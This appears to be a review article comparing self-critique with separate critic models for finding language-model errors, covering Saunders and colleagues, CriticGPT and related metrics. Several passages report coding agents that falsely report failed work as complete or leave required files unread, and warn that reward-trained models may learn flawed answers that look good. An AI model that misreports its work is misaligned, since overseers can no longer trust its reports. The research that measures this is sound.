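# Self-critique and separate critic models for finding a language model's own errors

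## How a model's error is found, reported and fixed

People now act on much of the code, mathematics and analysis that large language models write. Some of it is wrong, and the person in charge may not notice. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the faults in summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a fault. Without help, they found the hidden fault 27% of the time.

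If the human supervisor may miss an error, the model that made it or a different model could look for it. The *generator* is the model that wrote the answer, and the *critic* is the model that examines it. In *self-critique*, the same model does both. A *separate critic* has different weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

### From detection to revision

Saunders and colleagues included six-digit addition among their training tasks because a short program can check both an answer and a critique of it. In an example adapted from theirs, a user asks for 505579 + 900050 and the generator answers 1505629. The correct total is 1405629. In the hundred-thousands column, 5 and 9 make 14, but the generator wrote 15, as though a 1 had carried over from the column to the right.

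Repair takes four steps. *Detection* is judging whether the answer is flawed, which needs only a yes or no. A *critique* states the flaw, for example that the sixth digit from the right in 1505629 should be 4. A *report* gives the critique to the person who relies on the answer. *Revision* corrects the answer to 1405629. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

Early studies often treated finding, reporting and fixing errors as a single ability. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing separately. They showed models step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, and asked for the number of the first wrong step. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, got 53% right, while PaLM 2 Unicorn got at most 25%. They then gave PaLM 2 Unicorn the true location of its first mistake and had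 it redo the solution from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% when it restarted from a random step. A model that was poor at finding errors could therefore still revise its work, although the method was crude and consisted of regenerating the faulty step up to eight times until the model produced a different one.

A critic may also correctly say that a sum is wrong but blame a digit that is right. A supervisor who checks that digit will find no error and may dismiss a correct warning. Saunders and colleagues use the term "discriminator-critique gap" for how much better a model is at detecting flaws than at stating them. The gap's size and sign varied with the task.

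Failures of reporting are easiest to see in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Most people read the agent's closing summary instead of the full record of the session. In the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents keep extending their own code. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In many failures, the session contained evidence of the defect, but the agent explained it away or stopped regardless. In another 26% of failed steps, the agent named the specific failures but stopped without fixing them, with a median of 66 minutes left.

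A false report that a task is complete does not by itself show whether the model failed to find an error, report it or fix it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes reviews in which agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of those incomplete runs, between 59% and 96% depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. An agent that never opened a file could not have detected the errors in it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, but the sample does not show how often agents make such claims. One proposed remedy, in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, is to have the model write its report as a second output, separate from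 the answer, and to train that output only for honesty.

Revision can fail even after a good critique. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a feedback model the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and had it guide another model through up to ten attempts without revealing the answer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the best models still ended 15–25% below the level that full use of the feedback would have allowed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) only told models that their answer to a four-choice mathematics question was incorrect. Guessing at random among the other three choices would be right a third of the time. Llama-3.1-405B corrected 16.8% of its errors, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models, corrected 41.3%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

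A model can also correct an error without critiquing or reporting it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), researchers changed a number in the working of a word problem, and models sometimes still reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. A supervisor reading that working would see a wrong step lead to a right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same silent corrections in unaltered reasoning and found none, except where the test questions had probably been in the training data.

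### How far the critic stands from the generator

"The same model" and "another model" are too coarse to describe the experiments. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares three positions from which one model can judge an action. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares reviews by the generator with reviews by models from other developers. Counting the cases in between, there are six levels of separation between the generator and the reviewer.

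| Critic | Weights | Is the writing of the answer in view? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response | Same | Yes | A model writes a code patch and rates it in one reply (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Later turn, same conversation | Same | Yes | A user asks the model to rate the patch it has just written (Khullar and colleagues) |
| Fresh session | Same | No | The patch arrives in a user's message, in a new conversation (Khullar and colleagues) |
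| Separately fine-tuned copy | Same starting point, then further training | Usually not | A developer trains a copy of the generator on written critiques |
| Another model of the family | Different, same developer | Usually not | The small PaLM 2 Otter looks for mistakes by PaLM 2 Unicorn (Tyen and colleagues) |
| Model from another developer | Different | Usually not | GPT-5.4 reviews documents by Claude Opus 4.6 (Song) |

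A step down the table often changes more than one thing. Song distinguishes four kinds of independence: whether the critic has seen the conversation that produced the answer, whether it remembers earlier rounds of review, whether it ranks below the generator in some hierarchy, and whether it is a different model. In his experiment, using a fresh session hid the generator's conversation from the reviewer, but it also hid the user's original request, which a reviewer in the same session could see. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 changes how capable the reviewer is as well as where it comes from. If one condition beats another, the separation between reviewer and generator may therefore not be the reason.

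Papers use the word "self" for several different arrangements. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that "self-correction" is used for anything from a model rewriting its answer unaided to systems that consult a search engine. One method in their table is called Self-Correction, though in one version the critic is a separate model, with GPT-Neo criticising GPT-3. The "self-critiquing" models of Saunders and colleagues use the same weights to answer and criticise, but the critic receives only the question and the finished answer, much as in a fresh session. In Tao and colleagues' "self-revision", the prompt presents the model's own earlier answer as the work of another annotator. One kind of "self-generated" feedback in Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes from a model that has access to the correct answer.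 Kamoi and colleagues reserve the term *intrinsic self-correction* for the strict case, in which a model revises its answer with no information from outside itself.

The source of the text under review also matters. *On-policy* text is text that the model under test generated, while *off-policy* text comes from elsewhere, such as a person, another model or a file of prepared examples. Researchers can place off-policy text in the model's own turn of a conversation, so that the model appears to have written it. Every model then judges identical material, but the results may mislead. A model that computed 1505629 itself presumably has some weakness that produced the 5, and the same weakness may spoil its check. A model that finds 1505629 already in its turn may not have that weakness. Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient towards actions they had generated, and much less lenient,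 or not lenient at all, towards actions from elsewhere. A developer who tests a self-critic only on prepared examples can therefore overrate it.

### External feedback and second opinions

*External feedback* is information about an answer that comes from outside the generator, whether from a person, a tool, a test or another model. For the sum, a calculator's result of 1405629 gives the generator information that its own attempt did not supply. A crashed program does the same for code, as does a failed proof check for mathematics.

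Another model belongs on the list only with a reservation, because it may make the same error as the generator. When asked about the sum, it has the same two numbers and adds them the way it learned to. If it also makes an extra carry in the same column, it will approve the wrong total, and its agreement will give the user no new information. A second model's opinion is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the generator's, and Song warns that choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee this.

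Tao and colleagues measured the effect of revision in bits. They ran each model ten times before and after revision, took the share of runs, *p*, that gave the right answer, and counted the fall in −log₂ *p* as the information gained. A model that is right in 4 runs of 10 before revising and 8 of 10 after gains one bit, and a model that goes from 8 to 4 loses one. On the mathematics questions, models that reread their own answers gained close to nothing, and on rating film reviews they lost information. Tao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without information from outside. The experiments show only that these models, with these prompts, did not improve. The measure restates accuracy on another scale, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, and an arithmetic question already contains everything that determines its answer, so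 a careful second pass could correct a carrying error without new information.

External feedback is limited too, because a test catches only the errors it checks for. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business-management software. Misspelt field names and bad imports raised errors that the agent could act on, but poor business decisions and breaches of company policy raised none, and the agent almost always reported success.

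Experimenters sometimes use an *oracle label*, the known right answer, to tell a model whether it erred. Tao and colleagues used such labels to study revision without relying on the models to detect their own errors. Kamoi and colleagues class systems that depend on these labels as unrealistic, because a user who already had the right answer would not need the model's.

### Measuring a critic

Suppose a critic reviews 100 sums, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 25 sums, 15 of them wrong and 10 right.

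The critic's *detection rate*, or *recall*, is the share of wrong sums that it flags (15 out of 20, or 75%). Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of right sums that it flags (10 out of 80, or 12.5%). *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct (15 out of 25, or 60%). *F1* combines recall and precision in a single number that is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

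A critic's precision depends on how common errors are. If the same critic checks 1,000 sums of which only 20 are wrong, and its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, it will catch 15 of the errors but also flag about 122 correct sums. Its precision drops to 11%. As a generator improves, a larger share of the critic's flags will be false alarms unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

A useless critic can get a high F1 score when errors are common. In Tyen and colleagues' data, 85% of the solutions had wrong final answers. They computed F1 separately for identifying wrong and right solutions, then averaged the two scores, weighted by how common each type was. A critic that calls every solution wrong scores 0.92 on the wrong solutions and zero on the right ones, for a weighted average of 0.78. Several models they tested scored below that.

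For longer documents, researchers usually plant errors and count how many a critic finds. In Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), each document held five planted errors, and a fresh-session reviewer reported 4.5 findings on average, 1.4 of which matched planted errors. This gives a precision of about 31% and a recall of about 28%, though the published figures differ slightly because they are averaged document by document. Nobody can compute a false-alarm rate from this test, because there is no count of the error-free places in a document. The precision may also be understated, since a real flaw that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

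A reviewer's score depends on how strictly its comments must match the known errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in research papers and counts a comment only if it quotes the altered passage and a judging model agrees that the comment explains the same error. This score measures critique, because a reviewer gets no credit for sensing that a page is wrong without identifying the error. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors by this standard when simply asked for a review, and 71.6% inside a purpose-built reviewing system.

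Some critics give a rating instead of a yes or no. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer gets a better rating than a randomly chosen flawed one. Suppose three sound answers receive 9, 8 and 5 out of 10, and two flawed ones receive 6 and 3. The sound answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and rating every sound answer above every flawed one gives 1. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of their own code patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response as the patch.

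AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If the critic added two points to every rating, and the scale went high enough to fit them, its AUROC would still be 0.83. But if answers rated 7 or more are accepted, the flawed answer that was rated 6 would now pass.

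## The case for having a model critique itself

The case for self-critique depends mainly on a claim by Saunders and colleagues that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which would explain how a model could make an error and then find it. Self-critique also has three practical advantages. The model still has whatever knowledge it used to write the answer, a critic exactly as capable as the generator is always available, and the developer doesn't have to build a second system.

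### Why checking can be easier than producing

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A computer can check a proposed trip through 20 points in a few dozen steps by confirming that each point appears once and that a link joins it to the next. Finding a trip may require a search, and 20 points allow about 60 quadrillion possible round trips. Good algorithms skip most of these, but nobody has found an algorithm that stays fast on every large network. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

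A language model can show the same gap. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a small model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. It learned to identify the cycle in each pair without learning to produce one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to search. Anyone who can check a solution can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, but this may take too long. In creative work, the check is only a rough judgement of quality, so picking the best-rated candidate raises the average quality without guaranteeing a good result.

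Saunders and colleagues extend this theory to supervision. They compare the human supervisor to a computer that can do only quick calculations, and the model to one with unlimited power. If people train a model by demonstrating a task, it learns only what they can do themselves, which corresponds to P. If they judge its answers instead, it can learn tasks whose solutions they can check but not find, which corresponds to NP. With critiques, a supervisor who cannot check a whole answer may still be able to check one claim about what is wrong with it. An answer then counts as good if no critic can raise an objection that the supervisor would accept. Problems of this form sit one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and critiques of critiques add a further level.

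In this analogy, the supervisor has the easy job. The critic still has to find the flaw, and a real model has limited power to search for it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof-checking system based on the observation that errors are easier to confirm than to find. One agent proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and how serious it is.

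Saunders and colleagues also concede that evaluation is not always easier than generation. To judge a plan for solving climate change, a supervisor might have to answer hard economic questions, which might require predicting the effects of climate change. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies another exception. When a question has many right answers, a generator needs to produce only one, while a checker must be able to tell any right answer from any wrong one. For example, a programmer can easily write a program that sorts a list but may struggle to decide whether someone else's convoluted program sorts every list correctly.

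### What the generator already has

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to answer and to criticise, so that it could use what it learned from one task in the other. A model may even recognise facts that it cannot yet produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

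Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither recall nor recognise the figure. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with a lot they could do both. In that middle range, a model that gives a wrong answer might still be able to reject it on review.

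In these tests, however, the researchers supplied the wrong candidates. A self-critic must reject the answer the same model has just chosen, which is probably harder than rejecting an arbitrary alternative. Recognition also failed when Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer but continued to confirm the old one as well, so a self-critic in that state would approve an outdated answer.

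The argument that a critic should be as strong as the generator has good support, because weak critics miss most of a strong generator's errors. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad problems. They then tested 29 critics on the same steps, and the weakest marked nearly every step as correct.

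In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones built coherent solutions on an early mistake. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old critic may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, whereas a developer who uses self-critique replaces both with each upgrade.

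### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people judge its work. The task was to summarise one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Hired labellers received a passage and a summary and listed as many faults in the summary as they could. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The labellers had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

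The summaries came from the model, a labeller working honestly, and the same labeller deliberately hiding a flaw. For each of these three sources, one labeller worked alone and another had help, so each text needed six labellers. The labeller with help received up to eight critiques from the same model that had written summaries, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful they were. The labeller could adopt a critique and then edit it.

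Labellers found about 50% more faults when they had model-written critiques to help them. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6. They took about as long either way, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

Labellers might have listed more faults with the model's help only because they accepted whatever it suggested. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had deliberately planted flaws in their summaries to judge whether each labeller had found the planted flaw and whether the other critiques were valid. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without (standard errors of about five points). The writers judged 71% of critiques valid with help and 73% without. Because labellers wrote more critiques with help,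 the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

People wrote the summaries with hidden flaws, so the rise from 27% to 45% measures how well the model helps with human errors. The rise from 54% to 78% concerns the model's own errors, but the writers' validity check did not cover those summaries. The experiment supports self-critique over no critique, but it does not show how self-critique compares with a separate critic, because the researchers did not try one.

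Saunders and colleagues add several cautions of their own:

- Most of the extra faults were minor, typically something the summary had left out, and some were nitpicking.
- Summaries have no objective standard of quality. When labellers compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time.
- The critic had learned from critiques by the same pool of labellers, so it may mainly have prompted them to be more careful.
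- The task was not very hard. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes, so the result might not carry over to work that people struggle to judge.

The model's critiques were also much less often helpful than critiques written by people.

### Do better generators make better self-critics?

A more capable model makes subtler errors, so its ability to criticise must keep up. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability, each reviewing its own summaries. Labellers found no fault in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The stronger models' flawed summaries were also harder to criticise, yet these models gave helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the weaker models did.

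The trend was less clear on addition and the other tasks that a program could check. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold after *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results. Developers have since used this method heavily.

Later work confirms that errors by stronger generators are harder to detect, but its findings are less consistent on whether critics improve enough to compensate. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers to them. On hard mathematics problems, though, the gains soon levelled off at a *balanced accuracy* of about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. These results are averaged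 over every pairing of critic and generator, and most of the models date from 2024.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade their own proofs. On most problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a critic that approved every step would match the solver's score, because it would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly. To score higher, a critic only has to catch more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three, labelled the vast majority of steps correct, whichever model had written them. GPT-5 was the more reliable critic of its own work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors in its own proofs more often than in the other models' proofs.

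A developer cannot assume that training a model to give better answers will also make it better at checking answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy at judging barely changed, going from 45.6% to 46.0%, while the middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2% and the largest one's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. The smallest model also got no better at judging its own answers as those answers improved. These models have at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

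### From critique to revision

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 made self-critique popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. The model needs no extra training, only prompts with examples of useful comments and revisions. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. For conversational replies, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. A later reanalysis attributed some of the gains on other tasks to incomplete initial instructions.

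Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 not at all. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good, even though about a quarter of its initial answers were wrong. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong, so the models could correct some of these errors but rarely detected them on their own.

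*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, used self-critique to produce training data. The model first answers a request designed to draw out harmful behaviour. It then follows one prewritten instruction to criticise its answer and another to rewrite it. In one example, the revised answer advises against hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Each pair of instructions expresses one of 16 principles about harmlessness, drawn at random for each revision. The developers then train a model on the revised answers. Criticising an answer in this way is easier than open-ended error-finding because the instruction specifies the kind of fault to look for.

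*Constitutional AI* also describes a shorter version in which the model rewrites its answer without criticising it first. Saunders and colleagues earlier made a similar comparison for summaries. Revisions based on a critique beat direct revisions only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. When the model wrote several direct revisions and chose the best, the results were at least as good. The smallest models gained little or nothing from either method. A written critique may therefore add little to what the model gains from a second attempt, but it is more clearly useful to a person who has to judge the answer.

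### Where the premises weaken

A model can fail to spot an error even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, often stop to question a step, but this does not guarantee effective self-critique. *Double-Checker* (2025) tested two such models, both small by current standards and trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, by having them criticise their answers to competition mathematics problems. The smaller model gave an informative critique in none of the cases and the larger in 8.5%. After revision, the smaller model's score rose only from 57.1% to 58.7%, and the larger's from 72.1% to 72.9%.

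Checking an answer also isn't always a separate, easier task than solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often solved the problem again and compared the results. When critics wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their reviews contained a mistake in the critic's own solution. A Hamiltonian cycle is easy to check because the checker doesn't have to find one, but a critic that solves the problem again loses that advantage.

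How easy an error is to find also depends on its type. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered chains of reasoning about images and had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the errors. Depending on the model, they detected 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of fabricated details, but only 30–68% of omissions. Omissions are harder to notice because the critic has to think of something that isn't in the text, and a model critiquing its own work already failed to think of it when writing.

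*Verification Mirage* (2026) presents the most direct challenge. Six models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six. Each judgement took place in a fresh session, without identifying the model that had written the answer. After adjusting for each critic's leniency and how convincing each generator's errors were, the paper found that all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a critic that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

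## The case for a separate critic

The models in *Verification Mirage* were lenient towards their own errors even when they judged answers in fresh sessions, without the earlier conversation. The cause may therefore lie in their weights. Supporters of separate critics argue that whatever caused a model's error may also prevent the model from detecting it. They add that a model may keep supporting an answer it has already given, and that developers can reward a critic for finding flaws, whereas they reward a generator for answers that pass checks.

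### Slips and false beliefs

When a model adds an extra carry to a sum, the error is a slip, and a second attempt will probably expose it because the model gets most columns right. A model that picked up a popular myth from its training text has something more like a false belief, in the sense that its weights favour the same wrong claim whenever the question comes up. When it checks its answer, it relies on the same myth and misses the error.

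In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had five sizes of Google's PaLM 2 answer school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, then judge whether their own answers were right. Larger models were better judges of their mathematics answers, but on TruthfulQA, models of every size judged about as accurately as if they had guessed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA errors came mostly from false beliefs, which also mislead the model when it checks its answers, while the mathematics errors came from faulty reasoning or calculation that a double check can find.

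They did not test this explanation separately, and it fits poorly with how they chose the questions. They sampled 64 answers to each question and favoured questions where the right answer and the most common wrong answer came up about equally often. A model that gives both answers about equally often does not have a firm false belief. The PaLM 2 models had also been trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes a model an assistant.

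Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured more directly how often models repeat an error when sampled again. They put trivia and science questions to open models, took each model's preferred answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

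Self-consistent errors were also harder for the models to detect. Tan and colleagues asked four smaller models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "True" as a rating. Depending on the model and the questions, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for errors that varied and between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent ones. A model may repeat an error because it has a false belief or because it uses a faulty method, such as a wrong way of adding, and in either case asking the same model again will not help much.

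Some errors are guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Repeating the question exposes these guesses because the answers disagree, but it may not produce the right date.

A separate critic can help correct a model's false belief only if the critic does not share that belief. Two models trained on the same web pages may have learned the same myth. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but other comparisons give less encouraging results.

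Their results with a second model suggest that its strength may matter as much as its origin. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes an answer and predicts whether the answer is wrong. On self-consistent science errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of that model had an AUROC of 0.83. Probes of two much larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both reached 0.87, though only the latter is from the generator's family. Probes of two models with three billion parameters reached only 0.81, but combining either with the original probe gave about 0.84. A probe needs labelled examples and doesn't explain its predictions, so these results may not apply to critics that write critiques.

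### Defending an answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written influences what comes next. If it opens with "No", the explanation that follows tends to support "No", even when the right answer is "Yes".

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then backed it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models over-committed to their early mistakes and so made claims they could separately recognise as false.

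This is good evidence against asking a model to review an answer while it is still generating text to justify that answer. It is weaker evidence for using different weights, because the same models that made the mistakes also recognised them. A fresh session might remove most of the problem, as it did when Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own code patches. Reasoning models may also be less prone to this snowballing because they write out their working before they answer, though they can still commit early to a bad approach.

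### Different rewards

Developers train a generator by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a person's rating or a set of software tests. Saunders and colleagues warn that if the person does not check carefully, the model might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. This training gives the model no incentive to expose those flaws, since pointing them out would probably lower the answer's rating.

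Training can reward a separate critic for pointing out flaws in a model's output. It must also penalise false alarms, or the critic would learn to flag everything.

This argument depends less than the other two on who wrote the answer. It supports training specifically for critique, but not necessarily a separate set of weights, since developers can train one model to both answer and critique, as Saunders and colleagues did.

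### CriticGPT

OpenAI applied the argument about rewards in CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT received a question and an answer, usually a short Python program, and wrote comments attached to quotations from the answer (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". A file in the folder "/safedir2" would pass this check despite being outside the permitted folder. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, explained that someone could exploit similarly named folders, and suggested a safer check. It also overstated the severity of other issues in the code.

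#### Inserting the bugs

Most of the training data came from a process that McAleese and colleagues call *tampering*. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. To discourage easy bugs, the researchers gave contractors a critic model and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers updated this critic twice during the project, so later bugs had to get past stronger critics.

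Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. With unaltered answers, they might not know of any serious flaw and might struggle to check an obscure claim, and they agreed less often about which critique was better. Critics trained without tampered code performed much worse in automated tests on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

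#### Rewarding the critic

After adding a bug, the contractor compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated, among other things, whether each critique found the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or raised a trivial one (a "nitpick"). They also gave each critique an overall rating, with instructions to favour accurate, complete and concise ones.

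The researchers then trained a *reward model* to predict the overall ranking, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT's reward therefore depended on finding flaws, avoiding false alarms, and matching what contractors considered a good critique.

#### Searching for a better critique

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off without retraining the critic:

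1. The program starts a quotation, which forces the model to choose a passage to criticise, and samples four versions of the comment.
2. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. It starts another quotation in each of these and samples four continuations, repeating this until it has completed four rounds and collected 28 critiques.
4. It adds a bonus to each critique's score for every passage quoted, and chooses the critique with the highest total.

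Suppose a critique with two quotations scores 2.0 and a longer one with five scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the program chooses the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and it chooses the longer one. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have meant repeating all the data collection.

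#### The critic alone, people alone and both together

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kinds of code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. Some started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source. The results below are for naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code.

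| Reviewer | Preferred to a critique by a person alone | Completeness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | Higher | In between |

People wrote more complete critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by removing some of its false alarms. Raters had no clear preference between CriticGPT alone and a person working with it, since the gap between 62.8% and 60.4% is within the margin of error.

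On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference in bugs caught mostly to the contractors making fewer comments, and secondarily to their not knowing particular software libraries well enough. They acknowledge that some people could probably outperform the models.

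The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT is closer to the choice between self-critique and a separate critic, because ChatGPT reviewing ChatGPT's code from a fresh prompt is similar to fresh-session review. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, partly because they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. On inserted bugs, McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT without the search. This is a rough extrapolation, and the inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's critiques without the search could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

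In another test, CriticGPT looked for missed errors in ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the examples were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers, so the comparison does not isolate how much the critiques helped reviewers notice errors.

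CriticGPT also has an important limitation as evidence for separate critics, because it and ChatGPT started from the same *checkpoint*, a saved set of weights, before receiving different training. Any falsehood learned before the checkpoint was saved could have remained in both models, so the critic was not independent. The main tests were unlikely to reveal such shared errors. People wrote the inserted bugs and had already caught the natural ones, so neither set was likely to contain many errors that only an independent critic would find.

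### Dedicated reviewers in use

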